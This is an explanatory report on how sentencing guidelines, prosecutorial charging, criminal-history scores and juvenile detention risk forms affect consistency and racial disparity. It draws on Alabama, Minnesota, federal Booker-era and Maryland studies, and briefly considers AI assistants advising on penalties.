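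Voluntary guidelines seem to reduce variation in sentences less than presumptive ones. In 2006, John Pfaff compared prison records across many states and estimated that presumptive guidelines reduced the variation in sentences for similar defendants by 57% for violent crimes and 54% for property crimes. For voluntary guidelines, the estimated reductions were at most 35% and 21%. But states that choose presumptive guidelines may differ from other states in many ways, such as how they elect judges or how their prosecutors bargain.

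Edwards and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one state that tried both. Alabama had no guidelines until October 2006, when it introduced voluntary worksheets for many crimes. In October 2013 it made the worksheets presumptive for drug and property crimes that it classed as non-violent. Some offences never had a worksheet. The researchers had records of 221,934 sentences by 355 judges between 2002 and 2015, nearly every criminal sentence in the state.

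They used a method called difference-in-differences:

*effect = change in sentences for offences with a worksheet − change in sentences for offences without one*

For example, if drug sentences fell by 20 months after the reform while sentences for offences without a worksheet rose by two months, the estimated effect would be a fall of 22 months. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed all of Alabama's sentences equally, such as a shift in public mood. To measure the effect on racial disparity, the researchers calculated this separately for Black and white defendants and compared the results. They did the same for the strictest quarter of judges and the most lenient quarter.

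After the worksheets became presumptive, the average total sentence for the affected crimes fell by about two years, or between 31% and 44%. The gap between Black and white defendants narrowed by about eight months, and the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges narrowed by about ten months. Gaps measured in months tend to shrink when sentences get shorter, but the racial gap also narrowed in proportional terms.

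The voluntary worksheets had much weaker effects. Total sentences fell by six or seven months, but neither the racial gap nor the gap between strict and lenient judges changed significantly. The reductions came from judges between these extremes. The strictest judges, whose sentences most needed to change for the sake of consistency, changed their sentencing little until 2013, and then changed it more than any other judges.

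These results come from one state and mostly concern less serious crimes. There were only about two years of data on the presumptive worksheets. The racial effect is clearest for the total sentence and less convincing for the sentence the judge actually imposed, which is often shorter because Alabama judges can split a sentence between confinement and probation. Prosecutors could have offset the reform by charging people with offences that had no worksheet. Edwards and colleagues found no sign of this, but they couldn't fully account for prosecutors' decisions.

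An AI assistant's recommendation would have the same legal force as Alabama's voluntary worksheet, since an official could ignore it without giving a reason. If officials treated it the same way, the advice would most affect those who already punish moderately. The comparison isn't exact, because the worksheet came from a public commission and a model can add a persuasive explanation to the number it recommends.

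### Why the prison gap can stay the same

While the Alabama study measured courtroom outcomes, the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, looked at who ends up in prison. The council and its partners examined more than 700 laws on violent, property and drug crimes and on parole that 12 states had adopted between 2010 and 2020. *State Sentencing Reforms Had Little Impact on Racial Disparities in Imprisonment* (2024) reports that, with minor exceptions, these laws had negligible effects on racial disparity.

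The disparity did shrink over a longer period. Black Americans were in state prisons at 8.2 times the rate of white Americans in 2000 and 4.9 times the rate in 2020. But many of the laws only formalized changes that police, prosecutors and judges had already made, and many others dealt with uncommon crimes. The council suggested that policing, the shift from cocaine to opioids and changes in the kinds of crime people commit might explain the decline, but it didn't test these explanations.

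This doesn't contradict the Alabama findings. Alabama was not one of the 12 states, and most of the 700 laws did not introduce guidelines. A reform can also remove unfairness between judges and have almost no effect on who is in prison. Suppose two groups are the same size, and courts convict 500 people a year from group A and 100 from group B of the same crime. Half the judges give everyone one year and the other half give everyone three, so the average sentence is two years, and at any time about 1,000 people from group A and 200 from group B are in prison for this crime. If a new guideline sets every sentence at two years, it no longer matters which judge a defendant gets, but the prisons still hold about the same number of people from each group.

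Ending racial bias by judges might not narrow the gap in prison much either. If they had been giving group A sentences 10% longer, the ratio in prison would have been 5.5 to one, and a guideline that eliminated the bias would lower it to five to one. The rest of the gap comes from how many people from each group reach sentencing. In the California school figures, too, most of the gap in suspensions arose before an administrator chose the penalty.

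The kind of crime matters as well. Alabama made its guidelines presumptive only for non-violent offences, but two thirds of American prisoners are serving time for violent ones. The council found that disparity fell least for violent offences. Thaddeus Johnson, who co-wrote the council's report, also said states would have to confront criminal history.

### How a criminal record carries inequality forward

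Suppose two men have each broken into three shops. Police patrol the first man's neighbourhood heavily and arrest him every time, so he has three felony convictions. They never catch the second man. Years later both men burgle a house in Minnesota and go before a fair judge who follows the sentencing grid. The first gets 33 months in prison, and the second gets a stayed sentence of 18 months. Race plays no part in the grid or the judge's decision, but if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, sentences will still differ by race.

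Most people would find the difference easier to defend if the second man had really committed only one burglary. A criminal record reflects both what a person did and how police, prosecutors and earlier judges responded to it. The score can't separate the two, so making judges follow the grid more closely would not remove any bias in the earlier decisions. School charts that count earlier referrals have the same problem.

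How much this matters depends on how heavily a state counts a person's criminal record. Ghandnoosh, Boxerman and Barry (2026), in *Re-Punished for the Past*, examined sentences of ten years or more in four states for the Sentencing Project, a group that campaigns for shorter sentences. Among people with a criminal record, that record accounted for an average of 30% of the sentence in Minnesota, 41% in Washington, 45% in Pennsylvania and 63% in Maryland.

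Across the four states, Black people serving these long sentences had criminal record scores 26% higher than white people's. Black people's sentences averaged 31 years and seven months, compared with 26 years and four months for white people. The higher scores explain only some of this five-year difference, since the crimes may also have differed. The study covered only people with very long sentences, so it doesn't show how much a criminal record affects the sentence of someone like the burglar.

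Ojmarrh Mitchell, an American criminologist, studied what would happen if judges had less freedom to depart from a formula of this kind. Florida uses a scoresheet that adds up points for the offence, injuries to the victim and the defendant's prior record. Above a certain total, it sets a minimum prison term, though judges can go lower if they state their reasons. Mitchell found that racial disparities would have been wider if judges had followed the scoresheet more strictly, so their use of discretion narrowed the gap overall.

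In Alabama, by contrast, limiting judges' freedom seems to have reduced the racial gap. Both results make sense if bias can enter through either the judge's choices or the facts that go into the formula. Limiting judges' freedom helps with the first kind of bias, but it can make matters worse if judges had been correcting for unfairness in the record. The same concern applies to any adviser, including a language model, that treats earlier punishments as plain facts.

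### The case for counting the record

Even critics of heavy penalties for repeat offenders accept that a criminal record is useful to a court. Richard Frase and Julian Roberts, whose research the Sentencing Project draws on, agree that people with earlier convictions are more likely to reoffend. If prison prevents crime by confining people, it makes sense to use it on those most likely to offend. Many people also think that someone who burgles a fourth house after three convictions deserves more blame, because the courts had already warned them. Minnesota's commission relies on both arguments.

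Counting a defendant's criminal record also lets a state be lenient with first-time offenders. If Minnesota gave every burglar the same sentence, it would have to either send first-time burglars to prison or keep those with long records out. Leaving the record off the grid might not stop judges from considering it. They would probably each weigh it privately in their own way, and the differences between judges would return.

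These arguments justify giving the record some weight, but not as much as states now give it. Michael Tonry, a law professor who has worked with seven sentencing commissions, wrote that their policies on criminal history came from "back-of-an-envelope calculations" and shared intuition. Ghandnoosh and colleagues cite research that people who go about seven years without an arrest are barely more likely to be arrested than people with no record. The risk also falls sharply with age, which guidelines rarely consider. The evidence that longer sentences deter crime is weak.

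Tonry reports that Scandinavian courts mostly treat earlier convictions as irrelevant to the sentence for a new crime, and that courts in England, Germany and New Zealand give them less weight than American states with guidelines do. Tonry has proposed that the record should account for no more than a third of any sentence. The Sentencing Project wants a limit of 10% for sentences of ten years or more.

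### Minnesota's revision of 2026

Minnesota has reduced the weight of criminal records in sentencing. After a review that began in 2023, the commission sent changes to the legislature in January 2026, and they took effect on 1 August for crimes committed from that date. According to the commission's *2026 Amendments* (2026), old felonies now drop out of the score after ten years instead of fifteen, and lesser convictions after seven instead of ten. Being on probation or parole at the time of the crime used to add to the score, which could turn a stayed sentence into prison, but now it only adds months to the sentence. Judges also have a new reason for leniency when the person has no earlier conviction of any kind.

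The commission also removed most juvenile court records from the score. Under the old rules, two juvenile findings for felonies committed after the age of 14 added a point to the score of an adult under 25. A 20-year-old burglar with two such findings from age 15, plus two adult felonies worth a point each, had a score of three and a recommended sentence of 33 months in prison. Now the score is two, and the recommendation is a stayed sentence of 28 months. Serious juvenile cases in which the court also imposed a stayed adult sentence still count, as do convictions in adult court.

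In the training slides *2026 Sentencing Guidelines Modifications* (2026), the commission's staff explained that the juvenile point predicted reoffending poorly and that removing it would reduce disparities. Few people qualified for the point, so the effect will probably be small. But the choice is unusually easy, because the state can reduce inequality without losing much useful information about risk. Deciding whether to count recent adult felonies is harder, since they do help to predict new crimes.

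Reitz, Uggen and colleagues at the University of Minnesota endorsed the package in their 2025 *Testimony to the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission*. In *Feedback on Sentencing guidelines*, the Minnesota Chiefs of Police Association objected to proposed changes that it expected would shorten sentences for serious and repeat offenders. But the package also moved several kinds of assault to higher rows of the grid, so it wasn't uniformly lenient. It applies only to crimes committed since August, so it is too early to know how it has affected sentences.

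The commission has already proposed a further change, which would end a practice that lawyers call "Hernandizing" after a 1981 case. When a Minnesota court sentences someone for several felonies on the same day, each conviction can raise the score for the next. Someone with a clean record who has burgled four houses could therefore have a score of zero for the first burglary and three for the fourth, which is enough for prison. Reisner (2026), in *County Attorneys Oppose Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Proposal*, reports that supporters point to the cumulative weight of these sentences and to racial disparities.

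County attorneys, who prosecute these cases, say the change would reward people who have several cases resolved together and would take away discretion. In *Chipping Away at Public Safety*, one of them, Corson (2026), calls it part of a constant attack by state officials on public safety and accountability. The change could take effect unless the legislature rejects it.

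## Where discretion went under the federal guidelines

A judge who follows a sentencing grid picks from a narrow range of months, but a prosecutor has usually picked the charge that determines the range. If prosecutors treat two groups differently, the grid can carry that difference into sentences even when every judge applies it faithfully. A good place to look for this is the American federal courts, where guidelines bound judges from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Researchers have argued since then about what changed.

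### The prosecutor's choice of charge

Suppose a man commits a burglary and police find a gun in the car he came in. A federal statute adds at least five years to the sentence of anyone who carries a gun during a violent crime. The prosecutor has to decide whether this burglary was a violent crime and whether the man "carried" a gun that stayed in the car. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) uses this example and notes that a lenient prosecutor might "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary. If the prosecutor wins a conviction on the gun charge, the judge generally has to impose the five-year mandatory minimum.

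Prosecutors also influence the facts that reach the judge. About 97% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and plea agreements often include facts that raise or lower the recommended sentence, such as the weight of the drugs. Judges can reject these facts, but *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) cites a 1996 survey in which only 8% of judges said they looked beyond the facts in plea agreements somewhat or very frequently. About three quarters of the district judges and chief probation officers surveyed said that prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence.

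In *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power* (1978), written before the guidelines existed, the American law professor Albert Alschuler warned that fixed sentences would transfer judges' power to prosecutors, who would use it in plea bargaining. This is the theory of displacement of discretion, which holds that when a rule constrains one official, the choice, and any bias in it, moves to an official the rule doesn't cover. The law professor Stephanos Bibas compared constraining judges to squeezing one end of a toothpaste tube. In 1987 the criminologist Terance Miethe noted that most researchers began by assuming the theory was true. In 2005 Alschuler wrote that making judges more consistent had led to "the burgeoning of prosecutor-created disparities".

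Starr and Rehavi think "discretion" is slightly the wrong word here. Prosecutors could already file or drop almost any charge. Before the guidelines became binding, judges could choose any sentence within a wide range, so they could compensate for a charge they thought too harsh. Binding guidelines took away most of that freedom, so the prosecutor's choice of charge had more effect on the sentence.

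### A gap that disappears within each charge

Suppose two groups of 100 people behave identically. Prosecutors can charge each person with A, which carries 12 months, or B, which carries 24. They charge 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second with B, and everyone else with A. Every judge imposes exactly the sentence the charge carries.

The average sentence in the first group is 18 months:

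*(50 × 24 + 50 × 12) ÷ 100 = 18*

In the second group it is 15.6 months:

*(30 × 24 + 70 × 12) ÷ 100 = 15.6*

People in the first group therefore serve 2.4 months more on average for the same behaviour. But a researcher who compares people with the same charge will find no gap, since everyone convicted of A gets 12 months and everyone convicted of B gets 24. That finding would show that the judges are even-handed, but not that the two groups get equal treatment overall.

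Now suppose a judge notices what prosecutors are doing and cuts only the first group's sentence for charge B to 19.2 months. Both groups now average 15.6 months, but the same researcher would report that the judge is biased against the second group, because its members get almost five months more for charge B.

### Following cases from arrest

To measure what prosecutors contribute, a researcher needs information about people from before they were charged. Rehavi and Starr linked the records of four federal agencies and followed 36,659 men from arrest to sentence. All were US citizens arrested between 2006 and 2008 for violent, property, weapons or regulatory offences. They compared Black and white men with similar arrest offences, criminal records and other characteristics, such as age and judicial district.

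These differences explained most of the raw gap in sentences, but Black men's sentences were still about 9% longer. The gap was nearly 13% in a broader sample that included drug cases. Black men also had 1.75 times the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum, and this difference in charging could explain more than half of the remaining gap. The researchers counted a charge as having no minimum whenever the records were unclear. When they instead used the minimum the judge recorded at sentencing, differences in mandatory minimums explained almost all of the remaining gap.

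The arrest offence is an imperfect measure of what someone did. Two men arrested for the same offence might have played different roles in it, and a prosecutor would know facts that the arrest code doesn't record. Starr and Rehavi therefore call the gap "unexplained" and don't claim to have proved discrimination. But if police arrest Black men for more serious offences than white men who did the same thing, the comparison leaves out that part of the unfairness.

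*Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) tests whether prosecutors inflate drug amounts to reach a mandatory minimum sentence. Until 2010, a person convicted of trafficking 50 grams of crack cocaine faced a minimum of ten years. Congress then raised the threshold to 280 grams, an amount that had no previous significance. Prosecutors can add to the amount police seized by counting drugs that an informant describes or that other members of a conspiracy sold. If they were inflating the total to reach the minimum, the number of cases at 280 grams should have risen after 2010.

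In records of about 50,000 sentences from 1999 to 2015, the share of cases with 280 to 290 grams rose from about 0.5% to 3.8%. The increase was 1.4 percentage points for white defendants and 3.4 points for Black and Hispanic defendants. Most of the extra cases seem to have come from below the threshold for the minimum sentence, so prosecutors were probably raising amounts to reach it more often than bargaining them down to it.

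Differences in drug dealing don't seem to explain the racial difference. Before 2010, recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams were distributed almost identically across racial groups. There were only 544 white defendants after 2010, but a gap this large appeared in only six of the 500 simulations Tuttle ran with no real racial difference. In the prosecutors' own case files, about 20 to 30% of prosecutors accounted for the increase.

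The motive is harder to establish. The racial difference was larger in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur. This suggests prejudice, but search rates are a crude measure of a prosecutor's attitudes. Whatever the motive, even a fair judge would have had little choice about imposing the ten-year minimum sentence once the file recorded 280 grams. The change in the law shortened crack sentences overall, although prosecutors' responses reduced its effect.

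### The Booker ruling

A jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing crack with intent to sell it, after hearing that he had 92.5 grams in a duffel bag. On those facts, the guidelines called for at most 262 months, just under 22 years. At sentencing, the judge decided that Booker had probably possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the guideline minimum to 30 years, and the judge imposed that sentence. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this broke its *Blakely* rule against raising the maximum sentence on facts that no jury has found, and it made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range, but they can go outside it if the sentence is reasonable. Three rulings in 2007 (*Rita*, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*) made it harder to overturn judges' sentences on appeal and let judges depart from the guidelines because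 they disagreed with the policy behind them. Judges remained bound by mandatory minimums throughout.

Judges used their new freedom immediately. The share of sentences outside the recommended range jumped from about 30% to about 40%, and nearly all of these departures were downward. Average sentences still hardly changed. The typical departure was 29 months, but Booker added departures in only about 8% of cases, which would lower the average sentence by about 2.3 months. Starr and Rehavi calculate that a slight rise in the recorded seriousness of offences would offset this reduction.

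### Differences between judges

Binding guidelines do seem to have reduced differences between judges' sentences. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges, relied on the random assignment of cases, and found that differences between judges in the same courthouse had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. An earlier version of the paper (Yang, 2013) estimated that being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence before Booker and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings.

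In a smaller study of ten judges in Boston, Ryan Scott found that some went below the guideline range about as often after Booker as before, in around 16% of cases, while others began doing so in as many as 53%. Yang also found that judges appointed after Booker followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under them when they were binding.

Some of the growth came from prosecutors. Yang found that they seemed to use mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge, perhaps sometimes by replacing the original charges with new ones. A defendant's sentence could therefore depend on the judge even when a mandatory minimum left that judge no choice.

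### The dispute over race

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal guidelines, concluded that Booker had made racial disparity much worse. It compared Black and white men whose cases had led to similar guideline recommendations. Just before Booker, Black men's sentences were 5.5% longer. The gap was 15.2% after Booker and 19.5% after the 2007 rulings. In the same report, on Booker's continuing impact, the commission asked Congress to restore some of the guidelines' force, for example by requiring judges to give them substantial weight.

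Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, used records of all federal defendants and also found an increase, but a smaller one. After Booker, Black defendants' sentences rose by an estimated two months relative to white defendants', or 4% of the average sentence. Racial gaps were larger among judges appointed after the ruling. Prosecutors also responded by charging Black defendants with mandatory minimums that constrained the judge.

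Random assignment lets Yang compare one judge's racial gap with another's, but it is less helpful for the two-month estimate. Booker applied to every federal judge on the same day, so a researcher estimating its effect has to compare cases from before and after the ruling, and something else may have changed in between.

Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, studied four legal changes over about 20 years that gave judges more or less freedom to depart from the guidelines. Racial gaps were generally smaller when judges had more freedom. The gap did grow after the 2007 rulings, but mainly in cases that involved guns or long criminal records, where mandatory minimums are most likely to apply. Fischman and Schanzenbach concluded that judges had become freer to shorten sentences, but not for defendants facing mandatory minimums, who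 were more often Black or Hispanic. They think judges' discretion may reduce racial disparity, which would be consistent with Mitchell's findings about the Florida scoresheet.

Starr and Rehavi found no evidence that Booker had increased disparity, and some weak evidence that it had reduced it.

Judges could still be responsible for part of the gap. *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2018) used random assignment and records of more than 500,000 defendants to compare judges by the party of the president who appointed them. The sentencing gap between Black and similar non-Black defendants was three months larger under Republican-appointed judges. If prosecutors alone caused racial disparity, the gap shouldn't vary this much between judges.

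### Charge or arrest as the starting point

Much of the disagreement comes from which facts researchers hold equal when they compare two defendants (the control variables). The commission held equal the guideline recommendation, which depends on the charge, the plea agreement and the facts found at sentencing. Its comparison therefore leaves out any unfairness in those steps, as the comparison within each charge did in the example above. The commission also controlled for whether the judge had departed from the guidelines, even though Booker had itself led to more departures.

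Starr and Rehavi argue that the bias hidden in the recommendation also changed between the periods before and after Booker. If prosecutors had been equally biased in both periods, the commission would have missed the same amount each time and could still have measured the change correctly.

Suppose that, in this example, the law changes and prosecutors start filing charge B against 30% of both groups. Judges are now free to vary sentences, and they give people in the first group one month more than people in the second for either charge. The first group's average is now 16.6 months, and the second group's is still 15.6. Disparity has grown from nothing to one month if we compare people with the same charge, but it has fallen from 2.4 months to one if we compare people who did the same thing. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures the total difference in how the system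 treats the two groups.

Something similar seems to have happened in the federal courts. Starr and Rehavi analysed about 120,000 cases that ended between May 2003 and September 2009 both ways. When they held the final offence level and mandatory minimum equal, the Black-white gap grew by 3.3 months, from about 3.2 to 6.5. When they held the arrest offence equal, the gap shrank by 2.1 months, from about 12.7 to 10.6. The decrease was too small to distinguish from chance, so the safest reading is that the overall gap didn't grow. With the arrest offence held equal, the difference in final offence levels also fell by almost one level. That is worth about five months in a typical case, nearly enough to explain why the two methods gave opposite results.

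Each starting point suits some purposes. A study of whether judges follow the guidelines equally for Black and white defendants should compare defendants with the same guideline recommendation. On that narrower question, the commission may well have been right that disparity grew. But its figures couldn't show that defendants as a group were worse off, and they were a poor basis for giving prosecutors' choices more weight again.

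### Years or months

The length of the periods compared also matters. If the racial gap had been growing by one month a year since 2000 for reasons unrelated to the courts, the average gap after any date would be larger than the average before it. A researcher who compared long periods before and after Booker would then wrongly attribute the increase to Booker. The commission compared periods of about two to three years.

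The commission's choice of baseline also made the increase in racial disparity look large. It compared the years after Booker with the period from 2003, when Congress passed a law to discourage lenient departures, to the Booker decision. By the commission's measure, racial disparity was at its lowest in that period. Jeffery Ulmer, Michael Light and John Kramer compared the years after Booker with those before 2003 and found slightly smaller racial differences in sentence length after Booker, according to the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*.

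Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden break in the monthly figures around January 2005, when the Court decided Booker. In cases sentenced just afterwards, the Black-white gap fell by four to fifteen months, depending on how they fitted the trend, but only two of their four estimates were statistically significant. They also tested 12 other dates when nothing relevant was known to have happened, and found apparent breaks in sentence length at four. This makes the drop at Booker unconvincing, but the results are still hard to reconcile with a large, sudden increase in the gap.

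An analysis of the months around January 2005 can't detect a slow change, however. Judges who had followed binding guidelines for years may have kept their habits, and Yang's finding of larger racial gaps among newly appointed judges suggests that some of Booker's effect arrived only as older judges retired. We can be fairly confident that differences between judges grew after the ruling, but its long-term effect on racial disparity remains uncertain.

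### The commission's later figures

The commission kept using its general approach. In 2017 it reported that Black men's sentences were 19.1% longer than those of similar white men in fiscal years 2012 to 2016. The Federal Defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, objected in a 2018 fact sheet, *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused*, that the commission still hadn't accounted for mandatory minimums, prosecutors' decisions or unfair rules in the guidelines.

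In *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023), the commission put the gap between Black and white men's sentences at 13.4% for fiscal years 2017 to 2021. It had changed its method, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that disparity fell. Much of the gap came from decisions about whether to send someone to prison at all. Black men were 23.4% less likely than similar white men to get probation, but among men who went to prison, Black men's terms were only 4.7% longer. The commission cautioned that these differences don't prove discrimination by judges, because its data can't include everything a judge considers.

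Opponents of binding guidelines have also cited figures that can't settle the matter. In an earlier fact sheet, the Federal Defenders pointed out that the Black-white gap in time served narrowed from 37.7 months in 1994 to 25.4 in 2010. These are raw averages, and the kinds of crime that came to court changed over those 16 years.

### Evidence against displacement

The arrest studies show that prosecutors' choices contribute to the racial gap, but not that the guidelines shifted the gap to those choices. Rehavi and Starr's data come from after Booker. Prosecutors may have charged people in much the same way before 1987, but nobody has comparable records from that period.

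Some researchers have tested displacement directly, with mixed results. Miethe examined charging in Minnesota before and after the state introduced its guidelines in 1980. Racial disparity in charging didn't change significantly, though it should have grown if bias had moved from judges to prosecutors. Differences between men and women increased slightly, and disparities in plea bargaining stayed the same. John Wooldredge and colleagues found that racial disparities in charge bargaining fell after Ohio restricted judges' sentencing, while disparities in sentences rose. Starr and Rehavi note that the Ohio study didn't cover initial charges, and that both it and the Minnesota study relied on simple comparisons over time. In Alabama, as the previous section described, researchers found no sign that prosecutors had changed their charges to avoid the binding worksheets.

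Booker allowed a test in the other direction, because prosecutors who could no longer count on the guidelines to constrain judges had a reason to use mandatory minimums more. At first they seem to have done so. In cases charged just after the ruling, the Black-white gap in mandatory minimums jumped by six to eleven percentage points, mostly because their use rose for Black defendants and apparently in smaller part because it fell for white defendants. But the jump was largest in a single month, and within about three months charging had roughly returned to its earlier trend.

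The toothpaste comparison therefore goes too far, because what a rule removes from one official's decisions doesn't always reappear in another's. Prosecutors don't always adjust to a new rule, and only a minority of them raised drug amounts to 280 grams. Other officials can also limit what prosecutors do. In 2013 the Supreme Court extended the *Blakely* rule to facts that trigger a mandatory minimum, such as the weight of the drugs, so prosecutors needed stronger evidence for them. In the prosecutors' files that Tuttle examined, the share of crack cases recorded at 280 to 290 grams then fell from 9.1% in 2011-13 to 6.8% in 2014-16.

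### Labels in a school

The charging example applies to schools even if discretion isn't displaced, as long as one person names the offence and a fixed rule or an adviser then supplies the penalty.

Suppose a district gives its administrators an AI assistant that always recommends detention for defiance and a one-day suspension for abusive language toward staff. In 200 incidents, involving 100 students from each of two groups, the student refuses to hand over a phone and swears, so both labels fit. Teachers write "abusive language" for 50 students in the first group and 30 in the second, and "defiance" for the rest. If administrators accept every recommendation, they will suspend 20 more students from the first group than from the second. A district official who checks whether the assistant treats students with the same label equally will find that it does.

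Letting administrators reject the recommendation would help only if they could notice the problem. An administrator who sees one referral at a time can't tell that a teacher would have described another student's swearing as defiance. A criminal defendant can have a lawyer contest the charge and can demand that a jury decide the facts. A student facing a day's suspension has the right to answer the accusation, but usually without a lawyer and before the administrator who will choose the penalty.

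An assistant that reads the whole referral could detect that both labels fit, but it would still depend on the teacher's account. If the administrator summarises the incident instead of pasting in the referral, the assistant depends on her wording too. Fixing the penalty for each offence, whether in a binding chart or in a model's advice, still leaves someone to decide which offence a student has committed, and in a school that is the person who writes the referral or the prompt.

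## Scoring tools and penalty charts for young people

Juvenile courts use tables much like the adult sentencing grids, but they often also rely on a prediction. An official scores how likely a young person is to reoffend, and the score influences where that person spends the next few weeks or months. School charts more often depend only on the offence and the number of earlier referrals.

### One arrest on a detention form

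When police bring a 15-year-old to a detention centre, an intake officer must decide whether to hold him until his hearing. American children have no constitutional right to bail, and state laws often allow detention for broad reasons. In 1993 the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a child welfare charity, launched the Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative, which promotes scoring forms to keep children out of locked detention unless they need to be there.

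Steinhart (2006), in *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment*, the initiative's guide to designing these forms, explains that they should measure only the risk that the child commits another offence before the hearing and the risk that he doesn't turn up. Wanting to teach him a lesson is not an acceptable reason to detain him.

Local committees of judges, police, lawyers and probation staff usually choose the items and the points, borrowing from research done elsewhere. Of the initiative's sites, only New York City had used statistics to develop its form. Committees can easily count the same thing more than once. In Steinhart's example, a form gives five points for a recent felony, six for being on probation for a felony, and three for violating probation. A boy with a single earlier felony who broke a probation rule would get all 14 points.

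Maryland's current form, the Maryland Department of Juvenile Services' *Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (DRAI)* (2026), has six items. Suppose police arrest a 15-year-old for stealing a car and ask for detention. Nine months ago, after he was caught shoplifting, he spent a few weeks on community detention (supervision at home). He missed one hearing because the court sent the notice to his family's old address. That case is closed, and he faces no other charges. His score is:

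| Item | His answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 | 0 |
| Car theft is the most serious current charge | Yes | 2 |
| Two or more current or pending offences in the state's third severity category | No | 0 |
| Three or more misdemeanours in the last three months | No | 0 |
| Any alternative to detention in the last two years | Yes | 2 |
| Missed court, warrant or escape in the past year | Yes | 1 |
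| Total | | 5 |

Five points puts him in the high-risk group, for which the default is locked detention. The default is community detention for two to four points and release for one or fewer, so he faces a cell instead of staying at home because a letter went to the wrong address. The intake officer can choose community detention instead, for example because a relative is willing to supervise him, but needs the intake director's approval to release him outright. Some cases bypass the score. If police had found a handgun in the car, the officer would have had to hold him overnight.

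The same boy gets five points for the car and one for the missed hearing on the older form that Steinhart reproduces from Santa Clara County, California. He loses one point if a parent is ready to take charge of him, and anyone with six or fewer points goes home. A form can make officers in one place more consistent, but the result still depends on what its writers chose to count.

The outcome also depends on the table that converts the score into a decision. Under the policy that Maryland published in March 2025, the default for a high-risk young person with no violent or firearm charge was community detention. By February 2026 the default was locked detention, although the same young person would have received the same score on both dates.

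Maryland had replaced its previous form because it no longer predicted much. Schlossman, Betsinger and Altekruse (2025), in *Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (DRAI) Validation Study*, followed 603 young people from screening to their hearing. On the old form, 18% of the low-risk group had a new arrest in that time, compared with 22% of the moderate-risk group and 21% of the high-risk group. The form was somewhat better at predicting missed hearings. Yet in the two years studied, intake officers sent 82% of high-risk young people to locked detention, so they had been relying on a score that barely predicted new arrests.

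The researchers tried more than 250 possible predictors to build the new form. The rates of new arrest for the three groups are now 11%, 28% and 45%, a big improvement. But these figures come from the same 603 people whose records the researchers used to choose the items, so the form will probably predict less well for new cases.

### Longer assessments and Florida's matrix

After a court has found that a young person committed an offence, a probation officer has more time and can use a longer assessment. One common choice is the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI). The officer works through 42 items on past offences, family, school, friends, drug use, leisure, personality and attitudes, and adds them up to get a risk level, which the officer can override. With the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY), the officer rates 24 risk factors and checks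 for six protective factors, such as strong social support. The officer then considers the ratings together, without adding them up, and judges whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high.

Like other risk scores, neither assessment specifies a penalty. Both are supposed to show what help would make a young person less likely to reoffend, but a judge could also treat a girl's drug use and chaotic home life as reasons to place her in an institution.

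Florida's disposition matrix combines the seriousness of the offence with the assessed risk of reoffending, as Wayne State University's *What is a disposition matrix?* explains. Each cell contains a range of dispositions, and the state reserves residential placement for the highest-risk young people. The probation officer uses the matrix to recommend a disposition to the judge, who can choose a different one.

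The seriousness of a young person's offence is often a poor guide to their risk of reoffending. In *Disposition Matrix for Court Recommendations* (Baglivio, Greenwald and Russell, 2015), a study of Florida's matrix, 42% of young people with violent offences were at low risk. The study compared the matrix with the dispositions of 38,117 young people whose supervision or placement ended in 2010-11. About 92% of dispositions were within the suggested range, 6% were harsher and 2% more lenient. Of the young people whose dispositions were within the range, 19% reoffended, compared with 39% of the rest. Reoffending was lowest among those who got the least restrictive option in their range.

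This support for following the matrix could be weaker than it looks, because judges may have gone outside the range when they knew something worrying about the young person that wasn't in the assessment. Such a person might have been more likely to reoffend wherever the judge sent them. The study can't rule this out, so we don't know how much reoffending would have fallen if judges had followed the matrix every time.

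### Overrides

When officials override the score on a detention form, they mostly do so to detain a child. Steinhart reports that officials rarely released a child whose score called for detention, while sites with a new form often detained more than half of the children who qualified for release. The initiative's advisers suggested limiting that share to 15 to 20%.

The override rate is the percentage of children qualifying for release whom a centre detains anyway. If 100 of the 200 children a centre screens qualify for release and it detains 20 of those 100, its override rate is 20%. If the centre divided by all 200 children, it would report 10% and appear to be well within the limit.

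Some of these overrides came from staff who disliked the form. Others happened because nobody could find a parent, or because the parent couldn't leave work to collect the child. Steinhart warns that such reasons could increase the detention of children from poor families and minority neighbourhoods. A site might also write "home confinement" into its decision scale before it had such a programme, and officers would lock up children with middling scores because they had nowhere else to send them.

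Maryland's figures show a similar pattern. Where intake officers had some discretion, they imposed locked or community detention on 23% of the 1,183 young people with low-risk scores, and something milder than locked detention on 18% of the 54 with high-risk scores. That is roughly 270 decisions stricter than the score indicated and 10 milder ones. Some of the stricter decisions followed the department's policy on serious charges, so not all of them were individual officers' choices.

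Officers had to record a reason for each override. In 193 of the 258 overrides that Schlossman and colleagues examined, the officer had chosen "Other" and either left the explanation blank or written something uninformative. The department has since expanded the list of reasons and now requires officers who choose "Other" to specify what they mean.

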